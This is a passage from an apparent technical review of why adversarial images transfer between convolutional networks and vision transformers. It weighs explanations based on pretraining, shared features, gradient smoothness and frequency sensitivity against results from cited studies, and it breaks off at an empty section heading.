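The largest BiT, a CNN, resisted adversarial images made with ResNet-50 as well as ViT-B/16 did, including those from the stronger, multi-step attack. Neither network is robust in general, since multi-step attacks aimed directly at them reduced both to 0% accuracy.

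Pretraining can't be the only reason. BiT-M-R50x1 had the same pretraining, and the multi-step images fooled it 55.3% of the time, more than twice as often as ViT-B/16. Size may also matter, since BiT-M-R152x4 has 936 million weights and BiT-M-R50x1 has 25 million. But ViT-B/16 was as resistant as the larger BiT with only 86 million, so its design or its particular training recipe probably contributes too.

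Adversarial images can also transfer poorly between CNNs with different training histories. BiT-M-R50x1 is a variant of ResNet-50, yet images crafted against it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, about as often as images crafted against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 (23.8%). Transfer from ResNet-50 to BiT-M-R50x1 was higher, at 55.3%.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, shared pretraining predicted transfer better than shared architecture did. Adversarial images made with BiT-M-R101x3, a pretrained CNN, fooled ViT-B/16 39.0% of the time, but they fooled ResNet-56 and ResNet-164, two CNNs that were not pretrained, only 5.7% and 3.2% of the time. Images made with ViT-B/16 fooled two BiT models 44.5% and 47.9% of the time and the two ResNets 9.0% and 7.5%. If architecture determined transfer, the images from BiT should have fooled the ResNets more often than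 they fooled ViT.

This result is less decisive than it looks because image size may also affect it. Pretrained networks usually process larger images than a ResNet built for 32×32 pixels, and shrinking an altered image can destroy the alteration. The pattern disappears on ImageNet, where image sizes differ less. Images altered to fool ViT-B/16 also fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 44.0% of the time and the two BiT models 40.8% and 27.4% of the time.

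Mahmood and colleagues also varied the pretraining of a source while keeping its architecture fixed. They simulated an attacker who trained a source on a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, with labels supplied by the destination, ViT-L/16. When the source was a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch, ViT-L/16 still classified 92.4% of its adversarial images correctly. When the ViT-B/32 had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViT-L/16's accuracy fell to 53.0%. With a VGG-16, which is a CNN, as the source, it was 84.4%. So the transformer was a better source than the CNN only after pretraining. A transformer trained on only a few thousand images is probably a bad classifier as well as a bad source, which exaggerates the contrast.

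### Comparisons with matched training

A few studies have tried to train both families the same way, but they measure each network's robustness, not whether the two share features. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small model with about 22 million weights. They trained both for 100 epochs and got almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%), though at first each network kept its own optimizer and augmentation. They then swapped parts of the training recipes to find out which differences mattered.

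The clearest result comes from an attack that pastes four small textured patches onto the image. ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of these images correctly and DeiT-S 47.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and random distortions raised it to 52.4%, so the original 28-point difference can't simply be credited to attention. CutMix pastes pieces of other images into the training pictures, so the network has already been trained on something similar to the attack.

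For ordinary pixel changes, the gap came from a detail of the architecture, the activation function, which is the simple operation a network applies to each number between layers. Both networks failed completely at a budget of 4/255 without adversarial training. After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 32.3%. Giving ResNet-50 the optimizer or the data augmentation of DeiT-S made adversarial training unstable. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smoother version. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%. Transformers and CNNs usually differ in their activation function, but that choice is separate from attention and convolution.

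Training differences explained only part of the gap on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best training recipe that Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 raised its score only to 6.3%. Training ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S gave 5.2%, whereas a DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 still scored 10.9%. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's advantage on such unfamiliar images comes from its attention-like architecture.

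Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, disputed the part about attention, although the two studies share authors. They trained every network in their main comparison with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. In the CNNs, they cut the input into 16×16 patches, as ViT does, enlarged the filters from 3×3 to 7×7 or 11×11, and removed two of the three activation layers and two of the three normalization layers from each block. All four resulting CNNs beat DeiT-S on four sets of unfamiliar images without using attention. One set, ImageNet-R, contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. DeiT-S scored 41.9% on it, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 39.2%, and the new CNNs scored 45.9% to 48.7%.

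The patch step alone produced a large share of the improvement. In one of the four CNNs, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.3% to 44.8%. The plain ViT, which is the transformer that adversarial images from CNNs fool least often, also uses 16×16 patches, so patches might contribute to the transfer gap. The study did not test adversarial images, but its CNNs would be useful targets. If adversarial images made on ResNet-50 also failed to fool them, patches would be a better explanation for the gap than attention.

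Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object in principle to training both families with the same recipe, because a recipe that suits one can handicap the other. They point out that the shortened training in Bai and colleagues' comparison made DeiT underperform. Bai and colleagues' own results support the general concern. When DeiT-S went through adversarial training with the CNN recipe, its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.6 percentage points, to 59.9%. Pinto and colleagues therefore let each family keep its best recipe and compared 13 large networks, nearly all pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The CNNs included ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices from transformers but uses no attention.

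That is sensible for choosing a network, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of architecture. Each effect can also depend on the other. To find out whether architecture affects features, researchers would need to train both families with more than one recipe and check whether the gap remains.

One of Pinto and colleagues' experiments does bear on which features networks use. They joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and fine-tuned each network to tell the two combinations apart. Either half was enough to get every answer right. When they then randomized the pictures, all 13 networks stayed at least 95% accurate, but when they randomized the digits, accuracy fell to between 48 and 53%, about chance. Both transformers and CNNs had relied on the digit, not the picture.

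On photographs, the two families also overlapped in how much accuracy they lost to a misleading background. Replacing a background from the same class with one from another class lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 7.0 percentage points for the BiTs, 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers and 2.9 to 3.6 for the ConvNeXts. These tests show that both families can favor the same kind of information, at least when one cue is much simpler than the other. They are too coarse to show whether the families share the many small features that adversarial images exploit.

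Equal robustness is even weaker evidence of shared features, because in the linear example two networks with no features in common were equally vulnerable to direct attacks. The matched studies are still useful because they show which explanations to rule out first. CutMix alone can produce a gap that looks architectural, and so can the choice of activation function.

Studies that match the training can still disagree. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures with aligned settings and found transformers more robust than CNNs to adversarial attacks, while Bai and colleagues found them equally robust. On natural disturbances such as noise and blur, Tang, Gong and colleagues ranked CNNs ahead, while Bai and colleagues ranked transformers ahead. The result of a matched comparison apparently depends on which networks and which common training recipe the researchers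 choose.

Tang and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to the experiment needed to test the 2021 claim, since it includes a transfer-based attack and trains both families with aligned settings. But its main adversarial rankings come from AutoAttack, a set of attacks aimed at each network directly, and from a worst-case score that combines several attacks. These rankings can't show whether adversarial images made using a CNN fool other CNNs more often than they fool transformers. Bai and colleagues had a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S similar in size, accuracy and training length, but didn't report how often the adversarial images of one fooled the other.

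## Why do attacks from slightly robust networks reach transformers?

Slight adversarial training of the source CNN is the change that most clearly helps targeted attacks transfer to transformers. In the 2021 experiment, attacks made on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 caused ViT to predict the target class 33.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for attacks made on a standard ResNet-50. The two explanations for this have different implications for whether transformers and CNNs learn different features.

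Springer and colleagues argue that attacks from slightly robust networks transfer because slight adversarial training shifts a network to features that every other network also uses. Strong training makes a network ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks computed from that network no longer change those features. Zhang and colleagues emphasize smoothness instead. They argue that adversarial training makes the source network's gradient steadier, so an alteration computed from it depends less on the exact image and the exact weights.

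The shared-features explanation implies that attacks from the standard ResNet-50 fail on ViT because that network lacks features that the slightly robust one has. If smoothness is the reason instead, the standard network may share many features with ViT, but its erratic gradient leads the attack away from them.

### Whole patterns and their parts

The shared-features argument comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, in which Springer and colleagues asked what non-robust features respond to. These features might respond to artifacts, which are statistical quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible object. They might instead respond to small parts of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" well but is easy to alter. Springer and colleagues call features of this second kind "entangled" with robust features, because the small patterns occur within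 the larger patterns that robust features respond to.

Many small parts of a dog predict the label about equally well, so two standard networks can learn to use different ones. An attack on a network that relies on the nose's texture may not fool a network that relies on the ears. Adversarial training makes the most fragile details unreliable, so a slightly robust network has to use larger patterns. An attack that changes a larger pattern also changes parts of it that other networks use.

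The test for entanglement required a network that had learned only non-robust features and test images that contained only robust ones. The network came from the stricter version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which any reliance on visible content lowers accuracy.

The tests used inverted images, made with a representation-targeted attack that has no fixed perturbation budget. The attack alters a seed image until a network represents it almost exactly like a target image. The target's features appear in the seed only if the network uses them, because adding any others wouldn't bring the two representations closer. *a better index of similarity*, an article on Haydn Jones's website, gives the example of a network that recognizes cats only by their tails. If the seed is a toucan and the target is a cat, inversion produces a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears. A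 second network that recognizes cats by their ears won't recognize a cat in this image, although both networks recognize the original cat.

Springer and colleagues made inverted images with networks at several robustness levels and gave each image its target's label. They used ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and smaller ResNet-20s on ImageNet-9, a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table shows how many of these images two other networks classified correctly, in percent:

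| Network tested | Dataset | Ordinary images | Inverted, ε = 0 | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features only | CIFAR-10 | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| Non-robust features only | ImageNet-9 | 38.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Standard | ImageNet-9 | 94.8 | 51.9 | 76.3 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 47.2 |

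The networks with only non-robust features scored above chance even on inverted images from robust networks. Without entangled features, they should have scored below chance, because any robust feature they had picked up pointed to the wrong class. The margin is convincing on ImageNet-9, where chance is 11.1%, but small on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. So some non-robust features seem to be parts of larger patterns, though these numbers don't show how many.

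The evidence for universality comes from the standard networks' scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images inverted with another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% of those inverted with a slightly robust one. In a test of more closely spaced robustness levels, accuracy peaked at ε = 1/32. The features of slightly robust networks therefore seem more useful to a separately trained standard network than those of another standard network of the same architecture. Transfer rates for class-targeted attacks followed a similar curve, peaking at about ε = 1/16 for other CNNs. Springer and colleagues speculate that accuracy falls at higher robustness levels because the network stops using some useful features, including some that withstand smaller changes.

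However, this test has the same weakness as a transfer attack, because the inverting network produces the images by following its own gradient. Less robust networks change the seed less, and a small change fitted to one network's weights may have little effect on another network, even if the two share most of their features. A steadier gradient alone could therefore produce the same rise in accuracy. The drop at higher robustness levels is harder to explain this way, because a network's gradient doesn't become less steady as adversarial training gets stronger.

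### How a steady gradient helps

If the source's gradient turns sharply over the course of an attack, the alteration can end up exploiting bends in the source's loss that other networks don't have. Zhang and colleagues quantify this with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that shows how fast the gradient changes as the pixels change. Their measure of smoothness is the Hessian's dominant eigenvalue, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it bends most, averaged over the images:

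σ_F = E[ σ(∇²ₓ ℓ_F(x, y)) ].

Here ℓ_F is the source's loss. A lower value means a smoother network. Gradient similarity compares the source F with a destination G on the same image:

S(x, y) = ∇ₓℓ_F · ∇ₓℓ_G / (‖∇ₓℓ_F‖ ‖∇ₓℓ_G‖).

Smoothness depends only on the source network, while similarity depends on both networks. Shared features should increase similarity, because two networks that give the same patterns the same importance should have gradients that point in similar directions. The two explanations therefore differ on whether smoothness or similarity improves when the source becomes slightly robust.

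Zhang and colleagues connect the two quantities to transfer with a theorem about untargeted attacks. (The version for class-targeted attacks has a similar form.) An image counts as transferring if both networks classify the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly. The probability of this is at least

(1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [B(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (B − c_G) − [B(1 − α) / (B − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S),

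with these terms:

- 1 − α is the probability that the altered image fools the source. An attack that often fails on its own source can guarantee little about other networks.
- γ_F and γ_G are the two networks' error rates on ordinary images. They lower the bound because an image that a network already misclassifies can't count as a transfer.
- B is the perturbation budget, here the Euclidean length of the alteration.
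- c_F is the least distance that an alteration must cover in the direction of the source's gradient in order to fool the source.
- c_G is a distance in the direction of the destination's gradient that is always enough to fool the destination.
- S is the lowest gradient similarity on any image.

The source's smoothness enters through c_F:

c_F = min over (x, y) of [ min over y′ ≠ y of ℓ_F(x + δ, y′) − ℓ_F(x, y) − σ̄_F B²/2 ] / ‖∇ₓℓ_F(x, y)‖,

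where σ̄_F is the largest curvature on any image. An alteration can raise the loss by following the slope or by exploiting the curvature, and the term σ̄_F B²/2 is the most that curvature can contribute. In a strongly curved source, an alteration can succeed while making little progress along the gradient. In a smooth source, it has to make more progress along the gradient, so c_F is larger and the bound is higher.

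How much of this progress carries over depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. If the gradients are scaled to length 1 and have cosine similarity S, their difference has length √(2 − 2S). A perturbation of length at most B that moves the image at least c_F along the source model's gradient therefore moves it at least c_F − B√(2 − 2S) along the target model's gradient. If that is more than c_G, the perturbation fools the target model too.

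The bound doesn't predict actual transfer rates. When c_G is zero or positive, the bound exceeds zero only if S is above 0.5, and c_G can't be negative if the destination is certain of the correct label for even one photograph. The average cosines that Zhang and colleagues measured between ResNet-18 sources and VGG16 destinations never exceeded about 0.22, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these networks, even though many of them had high transfer rates. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

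### Why the effect peaks

Adversarial training makes a network smoother almost by definition. The loss it minimizes is the ordinary loss plus the most that the loss can rise within distance ε of the image. Near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, this rise is approximately

½ · σ · ε².

Training therefore penalizes curvature, and doubling ε quadruples the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that curvature drops steeply at low robustness levels and then hardly changes, because the network is already very smooth. Gradient similarity to other CNNs declines gradually over the whole range.

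These trends can produce a peak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the source's gradient remains 30% reliable over the length of the attack at ε = 0, 80% at ε = 0.1 and 90% at ε = 5, while similarity to the destination falls from 0.14 to 0.13 and then to 0.05. Multiplying the two gives 0.042, 0.104 and 0.045, so the slightly robust source (ε = 0.1) is the best of the three. The theorem doesn't multiply these quantities, but the trade-off works the same way.

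The reason similarity declines is less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger adversarial training adds more images outside the range of natural photographs, so the network learns from a different distribution than the destination did. They explain the harm done by augmentation in a similar way. The decline is also compatible with the idea that strongly robust networks discard features, which would make their gradients less similar to those of standard networks. The two explanations can therefore both account for the decline at high ε while differing on the improvement at low ε.

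### Better sources without adversarial training

If smoothness is what matters, other ways of making a network smoother should also improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried several, including sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method that also made ViT-B/16 a better source, and a penalty on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Neither uses adversarial images. These are the class-targeted transfer rates for a budget of 16/255, in percent, from ResNet-18 sources on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 sources on ImageNette:

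| Training of the source | CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10: VGG16 | ImageNette: VGG16 | ImageNette: DenseNet-121 | ImageNette: MobileNetV2 | ImageNette: Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | 53.5 | 33.6 | 60.3 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| Adversarial | 77.4 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 94.1 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| SAM | 92.3 | 90.9 | 76.0 | 92.1 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.9 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 98.2 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

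On CIFAR-10, training the source model with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) raised its attacks' transfer rate to ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 92.3%, a larger gain than adversarial training produced. Attacks can therefore transfer very well without adversarial training of the source, at least between CNNs on small images. But SAM also raised the average cosine similarity between the source's gradients and those of a standard VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196, so we can't attribute the higher transfer rate to smoothness alone.

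The gradient penalty is a cleaner test. It left the cosine with VGG16 almost unchanged, at 0.139, yet the transfer rate to VGG16 rose from 53.5% to 86.7%. Something other than better initial alignment must have caused the improvement, and smoothness is the obvious candidate. But this doesn't rule out a change in features. For a very small ε, the worst change of size ε to an image raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient, so penalizing that length is close to adversarial training with a small ε. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained in these two ways align especially well, so the penalty may lead a network to the same features as adversarial training.

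The gradients of slightly robust networks are evidence against the shared-features explanation, but they don't refute it. If slight adversarial training made a source network use more of the features that other networks use, its gradient should become more like theirs. With training at ε = 0.01, the cosine similarity between the source's gradient and a standard VGG16's went from 0.141 to 0.139. But the gradient at an unaltered photograph describes only the effect of very small changes, and features that respond to larger patterns might matter only after the attack has changed the image more.

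On ImageNette, adversarial training beat SAM on all four destinations, by 35.9 percentage points on MobileNetV2. Zhang and colleagues found that penalizing a network's gradient with respect to the image smooths the network much more than methods that act on its weights, such as SAM. Smoothness could therefore explain why adversarial training and the gradient penalty both did so well here. But because these two methods are closely related, slightly different features could also explain it.

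Across all the source models, smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 77 to 92% of the variation in transfer rates on CIFAR-10, depending on the target model and budget, and for 69 to 85% on ImageNette. Smoothness mattered more for larger alterations, because a small alteration mainly needs the right initial direction, while a larger one also needs that direction to stay right as the image changes. For transfer to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between smoothness and the transfer rate rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while that of gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

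This might explain why the best robustness level in 2021 was higher for attacking ViT and CLIP than for attacking the CNNs. If a transformer has to be pushed farther before it chooses the target class, a steadier gradient would be worth a greater loss of similarity. Under the shared-features explanation, the reason may be that transformers depend less on the finest details that standard CNNs use. The 2021 results don't favor either explanation.

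The match between source and destination also matters. Against a VGG16 adversarially trained at ε = 0.05, attacks from the standard source succeeded 4.8% of the time. The rate was 15.1% for a source trained with SAM and a penalty on the sensitivity of its class scores, and 35.5% for a source with the same adversarial training as the destination. Against an ordinary VGG16, the SAM source did better than the adversarially trained one. Smoothness alone can't explain this reversal, although another source, which combined SAM with the gradient penalty, did even better than the adversarially trained source against the robust VGG16.

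Zhang and colleagues used vision transformers only as sources, and none of the destinations with a named architecture was a transformer. They also attacked three commercial image-recognition services whose architectures they did not name. On Alibaba's service, untargeted images from a standard source succeeded 52.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a source at ε = 1 and 60.0% for one at ε = 5. These results show that the peak also occurs on a commercial service, but not whether it occurs on transformers.

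### Do robust networks learn the same features?

The strongest version of the shared-features explanation is that robust networks converge on one set of features, whatever their architecture. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* proposed this after comparing networks on inverted images. Ordinary photographs can make networks look more similar than they are, as the two cat detectors illustrate. Nine architectures had an average similarity of 0.67 on ImageNet photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *a better index of similarity*, but they scored much lower on inverted images.

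Making a network more robust made it more similar to networks of every other architecture, however robust those networks were. This result is relevant to the 2021 attacks, where the source network was slightly robust and the destination was not. The argument about whole patterns and their parts would also predict the asymmetric overlap that the study found. But the measurement depends on images made with a network's own gradient, so greater smoothness could again contribute to the increase in similarity.

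*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* independently developed nearly the same method and found a similar convergence. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, two ResNets and two VGGs came to share most of the image changes that left their representations unaffected. The overlap was lower when only one of the two ResNets had adversarial training. Adversarial training also increased the overlap in every layer between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on different sets of labels can therefore share robust features, which makes it more plausible that a slightly robust ImageNet network shares some with CLIP.

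Convergence on ordinary images seems to depend on the dataset. When Klabunde and colleagues retested the convergence claim on such images, it held consistently only on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect weak classifiers, since the seven CNNs tested were 57% to 86% accurate at ε = 1. But weak classifiers can't explain the lack of a consistent trend on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, where the networks at ε = 3 still classified 66% to 76% of the images correctly.

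Robust networks also agreed less often on the labels of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they make more mistakes, so they can disagree more often. For example, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 73.7% at ε = 0 to 56.8% at ε = 3. Agreement did rise with robustness when it was scaled between the lowest and highest values possible at the networks' accuracies. However, Klabunde and colleagues consider the lowest value unrealistic, because it assumes that the networks' correct answers overlap as little as possible. On inverted images, agreement rose even without this scaling.

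They then checked whether differences in how the networks represented the photographs caused the disagreements. At ε = 3, three of the four measures showed higher similarity for photographs that two networks disagreed on than for those they agreed on. The fourth, which compares each photograph's ten nearest neighbors, showed only slightly lower similarity. Differences in the representations were therefore an unlikely cause.

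The last layer remained as a possible explanation. Klabunde and colleagues trained new classifiers for the networks at ε = 3. These were less accurate than the originals but agreed with each other more often, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Earlier research had found that layers near the input settle first during training. The original classifiers may therefore have received similar representations too late in training to converge on similar answers.

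These results support a limited form of universality, in which robust CNNs trained on ImageNet have similar representations but don't necessarily use them in the same way. The results don't show that slightly robust CNNs share features with transformers, because every network Klabunde and colleagues list is a CNN, and they describe the robust networks in the earlier ImageNet study as CNNs too. They compared networks only at the same robustness level, so they didn't test the overlap between a slightly robust source and a standard destination.

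On ImageNet, robust CNNs became more alike up to ε = 3, the highest level tested, but class-targeted transfer from them to standard CNNs peaked at about ε = 0.1. Robust networks can evidently grow more similar to one another without becoming better sources for attacks on standard networks. This fits the idea that they discard features standard networks still use. It also means that their growing similarity can't by itself explain why their attacks transfer to ViT.

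### Changing the smoothness but not the network

The most informative test would make a standard source network's gradient steadier without retraining the network, so its features would stay the same. An attacker can do this by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image at each step. If images made this way with the standard ResNet-50 steered ViT about as often as images from the ResNet-50 at ε = 0.1, the standard network must already have had the necessary features. If they still failed even though the averaged gradient was as steady as the slightly robust network's, a change in features would be the better explanation.

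Newer attacks come close to this test, since many of them combine gradients from several altered versions of the image. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest class-targeted attack on a ResNet-50 without adversarial training made ViT predict the target class 41.5% of the time, a higher rate than the slightly robust networks reached in 2021. That result favors smoothness as the explanation, or at least better use of features the network already had. But the best attack in Liang and colleagues' comparison reached only 6.8%, and the two benchmarks may have used ResNet-50s with different training. A fair test would use the same standard and slightly robust weights as in 2021, measure how steady each gradient is along the whole attack, and record its cosine with ViT's gradient. If the slightly robust network (ε = 0.1) still had a higher cosine after the standard network's gradient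 was averaged to the same steadiness, that would be evidence that adversarial training had brought the features closer to ViT's.

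## Is transfer easier from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse?

Most of the attacks described so far start from a CNN, but attacks that start from a transformer often transfer better. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, for example, adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 almost twice as often as those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16. Different features can't fully explain this gap, because the difference between the two models is the same in both directions.

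### Why feature overlap alone favors neither direction

The cosine S between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network comes first. Suppose that both networks behave roughly linearly and that an attack moves an image a distance L along the gradient of network F. The attack then also moves the image L·S along the gradient of network G. If G changes its label after a movement of d_G along its own gradient, the attack transfers when

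L·S ≥ d_G.

An attack made on G transfers to F when L·S ≥ d_F. L·S is the same in both directions, so only a difference between d_F and d_G can make one direction easier. Suppose L is 24, about the length of an attack that uses the whole usual budget, and the cosine S is 0.1, an invented value. L·S is then 2.4. If the CNN needs a movement of 2 to be fooled and the transformer needs 3, attacks made on the transformer transfer to the CNN but not the reverse.

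So CNNs may simply be easier to move. In that case, images from any source should fool them more often than they fool transformers.

One network may also be a better source of adversarial images because its gradient is steadier, a factor the calculation does not include. If transformers have this advantage, adversarial images made with them should fool a given CNN more often than those made with other CNNs.

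The overlap may also be asymmetric, which a symmetric measure like the cosine can't show. If CNNs used only a subset of the features that transformers use, an attack on a transformer could change every feature a CNN relies on, while an attack on the CNN would leave the transformer with other features that still point to the right class. This is why transfer between the ten-input and two-input networks in the linear example worked in only one direction.

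### Coarse and fine patterns

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) reported this asymmetry and proposed a reason for it in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They used public weights for three sizes of ViT, several hybrids, and CNNs such as ResNet18, VGG16 and MobileNet. Their untargeted attack took a single step along the source model's gradient, with limits on the change to each pixel value of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness steps. Adversarial images made using CNNs rarely fooled the ViTs, while those made using ViTs fooled other networks more often. Images also transferred well among the ViTs and among the CNNs.

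The ViTs were also harder to fool directly. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, ViT-B/16 still classified 39.8% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 16.7% for VGG16. At 0.01, neither classified any correctly. This small difference can still matter for transfer at the usual budget of 16/255, more than 60 times 0.001, because only a small part of an attack's movement carries over to another network. A network that takes slightly more movement to fool can therefore resist the transferred attack. Not all transformers were this resistant, since Swin-S scored only 7.9% at 0.001, lower than VGG16.

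Shao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the frequencies that networks respond to. A gradual change in brightness across an image is a low-frequency pattern, and fine grain is a high-frequency one. They argue that CNNs rely more on high-frequency patterns, many of which matter only to one network. An attack on a CNN exploits these patterns and so transfers poorly. ViTs are less sensitive to them, so an attack on a ViT has to change coarser patterns that other networks also use. Shao and colleagues present this last step as an assumption.

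To test how networks respond to each frequency range, they attacked each network directly and split the alteration into frequencies. They then added only the low or only the high frequencies back to the image. These are the resulting error rates at a budget of 0.01, in percent:

| Network | Type | Unaltered images | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
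| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 24.3 | 44.2 | 66.6 | 99.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 20.8 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 98.2 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | hybrid | 16.0 | 21.0 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | hybrid | 19.9 | 24.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 22.4 | 41.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| ResNet50-swsl | CNN | 18.8 | 28.4 | 97.8 | 99.6 |

The high-frequency part alone was nearly enough to defeat the CNNs and the hybrids, but not the ViTs. The low-frequency part divides the families less clearly. It raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and 19 on ResNet50-32x4d. (The high-frequency filter also kept 36 times as many components as the low-frequency one, so its larger effect on every network is no surprise.)

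Later analyses mostly agree that CNNs are more vulnerable to high-frequency changes and transformers to low-frequency ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from attacked and ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Four CNNs then classified both kinds of image about equally well, but an accuracy gap of 10 to 20 percentage points remained for ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) attacked an image's phase, which determines where its patterns lie. The distortion was mostly in the high frequencies for ResNet50 and in the low frequencies for the other networks.

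*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports a different pattern for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network. The alterations for ViT spread over almost the whole frequency spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and BiT were concentrated in the low frequencies. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a frequency can make up much of an alteration without contributing much to the wrong label.

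None of these experiments tests the explanation for transfer, because they attacked each network only with alterations made for that network. The obvious test is to split alterations made on a ViT in the same way and see which part fools CNNs. It's also doubtful that high-frequency patterns matter to only one kind of network. Shao and colleagues liken these patterns to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed that attacks transfer because networks share such features.

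### A weak source or a weak attack?

Other researchers found transformers disappointing as sources. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) made untargeted adversarial images on DeiT models of different sizes, using a ten-step attack with momentum and the usual perturbation budget. Images from the smallest model, with 5 million weights, fooled ResNet-152 45.6% of the time, and images from DeiT-B, with 86 million weights, fooled it 44.7% of the time. Images from VGG-19, an ordinary CNN, fooled it slightly more often (47.0%).

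Naseer and colleagues attribute the weak transfer from transformers to the attack method rather than to the features. An ordinary attack uses only the last block's class token, although every block produces one. When they attacked the class tokens of all the blocks at once, the rate at which DeiT-B's adversarial examples fooled ResNet-152 rose to 54.3%. They then trained small additional modules to make the earlier tokens more informative, which raised the rate to 70.2%.

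Their claim that the weak transfer is "only due to the sub-optimal attack procedures" is somewhat too strong. The additional modules contain a convolutional block trained on ImageNet, so the improved source is no longer a pure transformer, which could help against CNNs in particular. However, attacking all the class tokens helped even without new training, and the complete method also raised the rate on ViT-L from 57.5% to 81.3%. Much of DeiT-B's weakness as a source therefore came from the attack.

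Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, got a larger improvement from ViT-B without training anything, by changing how the network processes the image during the attack. The change raised the average rate at which ViT-B's untargeted images fooled six CNNs from 50.2% to 83.8%, and six other transformers from 51.6% to 84.7%. ViT-B's images therefore fooled the two families about equally often, both with and without the change. The CNN figures may be somewhat inflated because Ren and colleagues chose the images at random, so some of the successes are probably mistakes the CNNs would have made without the attack.

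These results show that a ViT can be a good source, but not that it is a better one than a CNN. ResNet-50 and ViT-B were about equally effective as sources against VGG-16, a CNN. Attacks from ResNet-50 fooled it 57.9% of the time in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, and attacks from ViT-B fooled it 57.2% of the time in Ren and colleagues' tests, which used the same basic attack and budget but different images. But attacks from ResNet-50 fooled ViT only 14.5% of the time, so the asymmetry comes mainly from the low rate on ViT. That rate depends on the attack, since stronger untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 fool ViT most of the time.

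The low rates on large ViTs depend partly on the source model, not just on a general resistance to attack. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, VGG-19 and DeiT-B were about equally good sources against ResNet-152, but adversarial examples made on VGG-19 fooled ViT-L only 12.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those made on DeiT-B. The DeiT-B examples also fooled ViT-L more often than ResNet-152. The match between source and target matters, whether because of attention, training or both.

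### Both directions under the same attack

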